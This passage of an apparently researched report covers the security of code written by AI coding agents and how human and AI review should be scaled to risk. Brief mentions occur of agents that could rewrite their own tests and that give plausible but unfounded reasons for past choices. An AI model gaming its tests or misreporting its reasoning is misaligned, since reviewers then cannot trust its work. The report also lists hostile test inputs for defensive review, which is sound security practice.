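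Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes failed because they reproduced the project's original code, including the vulnerability, which they had seen in training. Agents did no better on private code, where they had no original to copy. They secured only 17.8% of the tasks based on the 35 Java vulnerabilities, which came from private code at the security experts' own companies, compared with about 21% of all tasks.

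These percentages don't measure how often an ordinary change is insecure, because Wu and colleagues deliberately chose hard vulnerabilities and built a danger into every task. Several of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models. One Qwen model helped write the tasks and was also tested on them, though it ranked in the middle. All six agents now have successors.

The rate depends heavily on which tasks researchers choose. AppSec Santa's *AI Code Security Study 2026* (2026) gave six models 89 everyday requests, such as building a login form, without mentioning security. About a quarter of the 534 samples contained a confirmed vulnerability. That is a much lower rate than the agents had on the harder tasks, but this study used scanners to find possible flaws, and scanners miss many.

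The benchmarks also can't show that people would do better. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that such benchmarks typically include no human-written code for the same tasks. Every vulnerability in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues is one that a developer originally introduced. The original developers would therefore score zero, but this isn't a fair measure of their ability because the benchmark wasn't designed to include mistakes they had avoided.

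### Whether asking for security helps

If agents can avoid a flaw but don't do so unless told to, a reminder should help. Wu and colleagues repeated all 450 tasks with four of the agents, adding a one-sentence instruction to write secure code, free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Working and secure without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
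| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

For three of the four agents, the sentence greatly increased the amount of secure code and hardly changed how often the code worked, so there is little reason to leave it out of the rule file. It helped most with file paths, memory faults and unsafe loading of objects, where about half of their solutions became secure. Solutions involving information exposure or requests to internal servers remained among the least likely to be secure.

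Kabanov found a much smaller effect, with an instruction to follow security best practice adding only 1 to 8 percentage points on the tasks in whole projects. The studies used different models, tasks and wording, any of which could explain the gap. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI code, also reports that most working solutions to SusVibes tasks stayed insecure even when the request contained hints about the vulnerability. A team therefore can't count on a 20-point gain from its own security reminder.

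More elaborate steps did better in Kabanov's study:

| Method | Effect on code that was working and secure |
|---|---|
| Instruction to follow best practice | 1 to 8 points more on tasks in whole projects |
| Instruction to reason harder | No improvement in security, and half as many working solutions |
| Threat model first | Total of 43% to 49% |
| Threat model first and security review afterwards | Total of 47% to 56% |

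A threat model is a list of what an attacker might want and how the attacker could get it. Writing one before the code makes the agent consider people the request left out. For the download page, the list should include a customer who tries other export numbers. The threat model accounted for most of the gain, and the review added a few more points. Together they used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone. For a login page, the whole process will usually cost less than an hour of a security specialist's time.

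Veracode found that models with reasoning write safer code than models without it, while Kabanov asked models that could already reason to do more of it. This difference may explain why their results seem to conflict. An agent that spends its effort on making the program work may never consider how someone could attack it, however long it reasons. In the study by Wu and colleagues, most agents took about as many steps to produce secure solutions as insecure ones.

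Even when an agent writes a threat model, it may not act on it. In several cases that Kabanov inspected, the model named the right defense in its plan and then wrote code without it. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on secure code generation, uses the term "knowledge-actuation gap" for cases where models can state a security principle but fail to apply it. A reviewer should therefore check the code for each item in the agent's threat model.

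Using a second model may help too. For 44% of the tasks in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, at least one of the six agents produced a secure solution, compared with 25.1% for the best single agent. The 44% is an upper limit on what a team could get by choosing among the agents' solutions, because the team would first have to recognize the secure one.

### Security flaws in real projects

Flaws are much rarer in real changes than in these tests. Liu and colleagues found new insecure patterns in one in 59 AI commits, and Kraishan found suspicious patterns slightly less often in agents' pull requests than in people's. But CodeRabbit counted up to 2.74 times as many security findings in AI pull requests as in people's.

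These rates can all be consistent with the benchmarks. Most changes to a program, such as a new color or a corrected label, can't create a vulnerability. Suppose that 5% of changes could introduce one of the flaws Veracode tests for, and that the model introduces it in 38% of those cases, as in the October round. Then 1.9% of all changes, or about one in 53, would contain such a flaw. A team that uses agents mainly for documentation could go a long time without a serious flaw, but a team that uses them to build payment pages shouldn't expect to.

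Earlier research found higher rates in public code. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites work by Fu and colleagues, who detected weaknesses in 29.5% of Python and 24.2% of JavaScript snippets generated by Copilot. Those snippets came from much older models. The same paper cites research by Dora and colleagues on web applications from five assistants, whose problems were concentrated in login, sessions, input checks and browser security settings.

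#### Missing access control

The field studies probably undercount missing access controls. A scanner can detect a user's text inside a database command, but it can't determine that export 5013 belongs to someone else, or that support staff are allowed to open it but sales staff aren't.

An agent may also enforce an access rule in some places but not others. For example, it may hide the "delete" button from ordinary users but leave the server function behind it open to anyone who sends the request directly. Looking at the screen would not reveal this flaw. The agent may also protect a file's download page but not a new feature that emails the same file.

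#### Published vulnerabilities

Researchers at Georgia Tech trace published vulnerabilities back to AI tools. This evidence avoids the main weakness of scanners, because somebody has found and reported a real problem in released software. But a count of such cases isn't a defect rate. It can rise because AI writes more code or more people look for flaws, even if each line becomes safer. The count also misses flaws in code that shows no sign of an AI tool, and flaws in private software that companies often don't disclose, so a low count is weak evidence that AI code is safe.

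#### Invented packages

A model can also introduce a vulnerability by recommending a package that doesn't exist. Most programs use packages written by other people, and a model that predicts likely text may invent a plausible name for one. If several users receive the same invented name, an attacker can publish a harmful package under that name, and later users may install it.

A developer who copies code from a chat will usually notice a nonexistent package because the installation fails. A coding agent gets the same error and can look for another package. But if an attacker has already registered the name, the installation succeeds, and some package systems run a package's own code during installation, before any tests start. The attacker can also include the function that the agent's code calls, so that all the tests pass.

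Agents that install packages by themselves need a safeguard before installation, such as a list of approved packages or a person's approval for each new one. A review of the finished pull request may come too late to protect the computer the agent worked on.

### Models that find flaws

Models can find many of the flaws that they and people create, such as the memory defects in Rust interfaces and the vulnerability in one of FrontierCode 2.0's merged changes. Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* calls AI tools for finding vulnerabilities mature and advises security managers to start asking an agent for a security review of any code.

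The evidence from early 2026 was more mixed. Walker (2026), in *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection*, found that Claude Opus 4.6 could detect up to a quarter of vulnerabilities confined to a single C function. It also raised many false alarms and gave different results from run to run. Walker's company, ZeroPath, sells a system built on such models, so it had an interest in showing that a model alone was not enough. When Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had found hundreds of unknown vulnerabilities, a reader of Schneier on Security's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster* (2026) objected that the company had given details of only three. Several stronger models have since come out.

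The type of flaw may matter more than the total. Pixee's *The Week Writing Code and Finding Bugs Both Got Cheap* describes the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly's tests of AI agents on targets that were new to them. Every agent could handle injection flaws and requests to internal servers, but none could handle access control flaws. According to O'Reilly, handling those requires knowing whether a record is supposed to be private.

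This fits only partly with the results on writing code. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, agents almost never prevented requests to internal servers. The agents in O'Reilly's tests could find that flaw, so agents apparently don't look for it while they write. A separate review that checks specifically for this flaw could therefore catch it. Agents were weak both at writing access control and at finding flaws in it, and a separate review will probably help there only if somebody tells the model who is allowed to do what.

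Pixee also sells security tools, and its article gives no rates for O'Reilly's tests. The distinction is still useful for dividing the work. A model can search thousands of lines for unsafe commands much faster than a person can, while the person writes down the access rules.

### The checks

Start with those rules, since the code can't supply them. For the export page, they might be:

| Action | Owner | Another customer | Support staff | Visitor who hasn't logged in |
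|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start an export | Yes | No | No | No |
| Download it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Delete it | Yes | No | No | No |

Each "no" needs a test that sends the request directly to the server, because users can do that even when the page has no button for it. The reviewer can log in as two test customers, create an export as the first and try to open it as the second. This takes a few minutes and would have caught the flaw in the download function.

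Next, the reviewer should list every place where the change accepts data from outside, including web addresses, forms, uploaded files and messages from other services, and trace the data from each to where the program uses it. Searching for the variable's name is a good start, but the name often changes along the way, and another part of the program may later read text stored in a database.

A few hostile inputs will reveal some of the common flaws. The reviewer should try them on a test copy, never on a live service:

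| Input | Sign of a flaw |
|---|---|
| A customer name written as `<b>Anna</b>` | The name appears in bold, so the page treats it as code |
| A file name that contains a line break | The log gains an extra entry |
| A search for O'Brien | A database error, which suggests that the text became part of the command |
| A file name that begins with `../` | The program reads or writes outside its folder |
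| The address of an internal server, where the page expects a link to a logo | The page returns something from that server |
| A request that fails on purpose | The error message reveals a password, a file path or another customer's data |

The flaw may still exist even if none of these signs appears, because some programs don't show their errors. A reviewer also needs to read the code at that point.

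Static analysis should run on every change, since it takes little effort and finds passwords in the code, weak cryptography and many cases of injection. Its warnings are most useful when compared with those from before the change, which makes the new ones easier to see. No scanner, including Veracode's, can confirm the access rules in the first table.

The reviewer should also look up each new package to check whether it existed before the agent needed it, who maintains it, and whether the project's own website links to it. A recently published package whose name closely fits what the agent needed deserves suspicion. The lock file, which records the exact version of every installed package, shows any other packages installed along with it.

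Changes to logins, payments, uploads or personal data warrant a threat model and a second review by a model. The review should use a new session, preferably with a different model, and the prompt should include the access rules. "Find a way for customer B to read customer A's export" is a better instruction than "check the security". The human reviewer should ask the model for a request that demonstrates each flaw, run it on the test copy, and keep it as an automated test after the repair, so that the test fails if an agent later reintroduces the flaw.

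## How much human review the code needs

Checking one large change thoroughly, from the original request to the access rules, can take a day. Few changes get that much attention, and many enter a project without any sign that a person read them. The risk depends on how much reviewers would have caught and how much harm a missed defect would do.

### What developers do now

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing record of people supervising agents, made up of sessions that open-source developers chose to publish through a logging tool called Entire. In the first release, from April 2026, with about 6,000 sessions, 44.3% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the developers' commits. In the September release, with almost 18,000 sessions, the share was 59.4%. Better models may explain some of the rise, but the sample also changed. The number of projects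 more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

Developers deleted about 30% of the agents' code before committing. Some of the deleted code may not have been defective, since a developer may ask for three versions and keep one. The data also leave out sessions whose output the developer abandoned entirely, so the share of all agent code that survives is probably below 59.4%.

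In Claude Code sessions, developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and corrected or rejected its work in another 45.7%. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns. Developers therefore do most of the correcting, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding that 91.49% of visible fixes came only after the developer objected.

In 41% of sessions, agents wrote at least 99% of the committed code. Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in these sessions, compared with 55.9% when they wrote part of the code themselves. Either the agents did better work or the developers checked it less. Static analysis produced 0.47 new security findings per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote nearly everything and 0.15 when the work was shared, which suggests less checking, although different tasks could also explain the gap.

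Pull requests leave a more formal record. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 pull requests by agents, and a person took part in the review of only 15.9%. Much of the sample comes from Codex, and Kraishan found review records for only 5.4% of its pull requests. The fairer comparison covers only projects that had pull requests from both agents and people:

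| Recorded review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| By AI and a person | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| By people only | 5.7% | 16.5% |

A person took part in reviewing about 30% of agents' pull requests and about 30% of people's, so a lack of human review is not specific to agents' work. About 26% of the comments people left on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, such as to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% of those they left on other people's. The remaining comments include both short approvals and real criticism. The records also leave out approvals without a comment and any reading a developer did before opening the pull request.

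Many changes are revised before they are merged. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, 45.1% of 475 merged Claude Code pull requests had further commits after the first version, compared with 41.5% of people's pull requests, and the difference was not significant. About half of the revised Claude Code pull requests, or roughly one in five of all those merged, needed a bug fix. Claude did some of the revision itself, as a co-author in 41.1% of the revised pull requests. Peralta and colleagues found no visible feedback or corrections by a reviewer in 79.1% of the merged pull requests they inspected.

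Surveys suggest that developers know they should check AI code more. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* cites Sonar's 2026 survey, in which 96% of developers did not fully trust AI code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing. Sonar sells code checkers and SRLabs sells security audits, so both benefit if companies worry about unchecked code. Also, a developer who skips only trivial changes would have to say they don't always check.

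Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 people who review code, and 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-written pull requests than for human ones. If doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human one. The survey recorded what reviewers said they would do, and the project records above show no such difference in how often people take part in review.

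### What review costs

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites Faros data showing that review time per pull request rose by 91% in teams with high AI use. Some of the increase may be waiting time rather than reading time. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that review time was still growing several times faster than individual output in Faros' larger dataset from May 2026.

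The volume of AI-written code is a bigger problem for reviewers than the extra discussion each change needs. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which analyzed 278,790 review conversations, found that people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code (cited in Rahman, Alam and colleagues, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 2026). Shen and colleagues mention a developer who used an agent to produce as many pull requests in three days as they had earlier produced in three years. Even if each one took no longer to review than before, the project's maintainers could not keep up.

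Code written with AI tools queues up for review. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, developers with these tools write much more code but do not release proportionally more software. Some of the work also moves from the person who submits a change to the person who reviews it. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the explanations, tests and responsibility that a submitter leaves out and a reviewer has to supply.

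#### METR's productivity trials

An assistant saves no time if checking and correcting its code takes longer than writing the code by hand. In a METR study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (plausible range 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

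The developers in that trial mainly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown applies to older tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up that began in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial were 18% faster with AI, and 47 new ones were 4% faster, but both results could be due to chance.

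The follow-up probably understates the gain. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of the participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take the developer 20.

METR has since surveyed 349 technical workers, in early 2026. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, though METR (2026) warns that such estimates may be inflated. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The task was to make a script run faster, so most of the result could be measured by timing the script. The gain may be smaller when someone has to read the code to check whether it is right.

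### Why reviewers miss defects

Agents' changes give reviewers more to read. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, the first version of a Claude Code pull request added a median of 48 lines, compared with 24 for a human one. Its description was also longer, at 355 words compared with 56. About 40% of the agents' pull requests had more than one purpose, compared with 12% of the human ones. A reviewer who expects a bug fix may pay little attention to reorganized code submitted with it.

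Models also write tidy code with sensible names even when the logic is wrong, so reviewers lose some of the usual signs of careless work. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision to a piece of code. Telling them that an AI had written it made no clear difference, but the more complex the code was, the more often they accepted wrong revisions. Complexity seems to have made them give up checking, when it should have made them more careful.

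A reviewer can ask a human author why an export sorts its rows by date, and the author may remember that another page depends on this order or admit that it was an accident. An agent will usually give a plausible reason either way, and a later session may have no record of the original decision. The person who submitted the change may not know either. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% named unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, compared with 14.6% for a human-written one. SRLabs considers this problem most dangerous in code for permissions, payments and approvals, where a reviewer has to know the intended rule before judging whether the code follows it.

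People's confidence is a poor guide to how well they have checked code. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Perry and others in which 47 people did security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. Developers in METR's first trial similarly overestimated their speed with AI. A team should therefore measure how many defects its reviewers catch, for example by having them review old changes later found to be faulty.

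### What AI reviewers catch

Many teams now have a second model review each change. Shen and colleagues tested how well this works by having three current models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, review 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All the patches had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but stricter tests and a check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. The models could read the project and run their own tests. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before it answers.

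| Model | Wrong patches rejected at low effort | At high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22% | 49% |

Across all settings, the models rejected 27 correct patches in 315 reviews, or about 9%. An Opus review cost about 9 cents on average and a Haiku review half a cent, so the reviews are cheap even if they catch only a moderate share of faulty patches.

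The wrong patches were hard cases because ordinary tests had already missed their faults. For 32 of the 55, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked, so a user might not consider them wrong. Without these patches, the benefit of higher effort was no longer clear. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which builds a tool that reviews code this way, though their results do little to promote it.

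The effect of such a reviewer depends on how many changes are wrong to begin with. Shen and colleagues found that the stricter tests reject about 17% of the Django patches that pass the ordinary ones. Suppose a reviewer catches 55% of the wrong patches and rejects 9% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 patches, it would reject about 94 wrong ones and 75 correct ones. The share of wrong patches among those it accepts would fall from 17% to about 9%, but nearly half of its rejections would be false alarms. Someone has to check the rejections, or the agent will change code that was already correct.

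*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on real defects from 174 merged pull requests. The best systems found about a third of these defects. GPT-5.2 found 45.8% of the severe ones after a second look at its own review. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found only 8.1% of the defects, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judges an AI reviewer by how sensible its comments sound may therefore greatly overrate it. Most of the tested models are from 2025 or early 2026, so newer ones may well do better.

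The projects' own reviewers had missed all of these defects, so finding a third of them is more impressive than it sounds. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) instead tested eight models, again older ones, on issues that human reviewers had raised, and none found more than 31%. Using both AI and human reviewers makes sense because AI reviewers find some defects that people miss but overlook much of what people catch.

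Frequent false alarms can take up a lot of reviewers' time. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judged that correct code failed its requirements. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer program, stopped paying for reports of security flaws to reduce the number of poor reports, according to SRLabs. A simple safeguard is to require a failing test or another demonstration of the problem before anyone spends time on a finding.

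### Whether a model misses the same faults twice

A model that reviews its own work can miss a mistake because it lacks the relevant knowledge, or because the session already contains an argument for the wrong answer. A new session removes that argument. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), models that saw only the finished work found more errors than models that reviewed it in the session that produced it. Repeating the review in the same session brought no clear improvement.

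Reviews by the same model also differ from one session to the next. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that two reviews by one model shared 52.2% of their combined findings, so running the same reviewer twice has some value.

A different model may have different gaps, but its errors won't be fully independent. The same paper cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one set of benchmarks, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The errors of more accurate models were even more alike. The questions were mostly multiple-choice, so the figure for code review could be quite different.

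How much human review the code needs also depends on the type of fault. A separate review can catch some flaws that agents overlook while writing code, such as requests to internal servers, but a second model can't make up for access rules that nobody has written down.

### Matching the review to the risk

Reading every change equally closely wastes attention on corrected labels and leaves too little for payments. A better way is to sort changes by what a defect could do, how easily the team could undo it, and whether anybody would notice:

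| Kind of change | Who decides | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Text, formatting, internal reports that anyone can regenerate | Automatic checks | Build, existing tests, static analysis, and a limit on which files may change |
| New features, database queries, caches, changes to what customers see | One reader who knows the project | The request and its constraints, tests the agent hasn't seen, and realistic amounts of data |
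| Logins, permissions, payments, personal data, deletion, schema changes, unsafe memory code | One reader and a specialist | Written access rules, attempts to break them, sanitizers or a rehearsed recovery, depending on the change |

Automatic checks can settle questions with a fixed answer, such as whether the program builds, whether an existing test now fails, or whether a page sends more than three database queries. A human reviewer is needed to judge whether the developer asked for the right thing. Reviewers should start with the parts of a change that could do the most harm, while they are still fresh.

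The reviewer's expertise should match the risk in the change, because a security engineer may be the wrong person to judge a database migration, and a database engineer may overlook a missing ownership check. For changes to permissions, identity or payments, SRLabs recommends writing down the rules that must always hold, testing at least one action that must fail, and finding a reviewer who can explain the change without relying on a tool's output. A change that nobody can explain isn't ready, even if it passes every test.

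The level of review should depend on the files and permissions a change involves, never on the agent's description of it. Software can do most of the sorting, for example by sending any change in the payments folder to a specialist. A change that spans several levels should get the highest one, unless the developer splits it. Reviewers should also be free to send back a change that is too large to read.

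Every change also needs a named person who is responsible for it. Many open-source projects already require something similar. Rahman and colleagues cite work by Hora and Robbes, who found rules on AI contributions in 118 of 1,000 popular projects. Of those 118 projects, 78% allowed AI-assisted work and 74% required human involvement.

### How many defects get through

Suppose agents produce 100 changes, and 20 contain a serious defect that the automatic checks didn't find. One reviewer catches 60% of these, which is 12, and leaves 8. A second check catches half of those and leaves 4. These rates are assumptions, and a team should replace them with its own.

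The last step is the most doubtful. A check that finds half of all defects won't necessarily find half of those that the reader missed, since both may be good at the same easy cases. If the second check would find 10 of the 20 on its own, the result depends on how many of those 10 the reader also found:

| Found by both | Found only by the second check | Serious defects left |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
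| 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | 8 |

In the last row, the second check catches no additional defects, although it performs just as well when tested alone. A second check should therefore work differently from the first, for instance by running an attack instead of rereading the same lines. It also creates extra work. If it rejects 9% of the 80 sound changes, the team has to look into about 7 false alarms to catch at most 4 more defects.

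A team can estimate the total number of defects by running both checks separately on the same changes before anyone repairs them. It multiplies the number of defects found by one check by the number found by the other, then divides by the number found by both. In the first row, this gives 12 × 10 / 6 = 20, which is correct. But the method assumes that the checks are independent. In the last row, where they are not, it gives 12 × 10 / 10 = 12, so the team would conclude that it had found every defect while 8 serious ones remained.

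Sorting by risk changes where the remaining defects are. Suppose the 100 changes divide as follows, a reader needs half an hour per change, and a specialist who catches half of what the reader missed needs an hour:

| Risk | Changes | Serious defects | Left if one reader reads everything | Left if review matches risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Medium | 30 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| High | 20 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
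| Total | 100 | 20 | 8 | 9 |

Reading everything takes 50 hours. Matching review to risk takes 45, with no reader for low-risk changes, one for medium-risk changes and both people for high-risk ones. One more defect gets through in total, but the number in high-risk changes falls from 4 to 2. This is a good trade if a defect in a payment page does much more harm than one in an internal report, provided the team has sorted its changes correctly.

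### The case for lighter review

Some teams could reasonably review less than this. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are quickly getting better at the skills needed for AI research and development. Human review is slow and misses a lot. If a team has strong tests, releases each change to a few users first and can withdraw it within minutes, the harm from a defect may not justify the hours needed to find it beforehand. Projects already merge many changes written by agents without visible human review, and Kraishan found no general rise in reverts.

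This argument is convincing for changes that are easy to undo, but it fails when the harm remains after the code is withdrawn. Withdrawing a faulty export page doesn't bring back the invoices a stranger has already downloaded, and restoring a backup may lose every order placed since it was made. Fast withdrawal also requires somebody to notice the problem, and a missing access check can go unnoticed for a year. Low revert rates may partly reflect reviewers' work, as at Google.

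Better models can still leave a team with more defects if people use them to write more code. If the share of faulty changes falls by half while the number of changes triples, the team gets 50% more faulty changes. The remaining faults may also be harder to find, because the model's tests and its own review have already removed the easy ones. Stronger tests help more than better models, provided the agent can't rewrite them and they cover failures that matter. Even then, projects can merge changes that don't do their job, as Qi and colleagues found when they reran accepted speed-ups.

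To test whether one kind of low-risk change can go without routine review, a team can stop routinely reading those changes and have a person fully review a random sample of them. If 50 reviewed changes contain no serious defect, the true rate of serious defects could still be as high as about 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 reviews that find no serious defect, and more if reviewers miss defects. The count should start again when the team changes models, because earlier samples are weak evidence about the new model.
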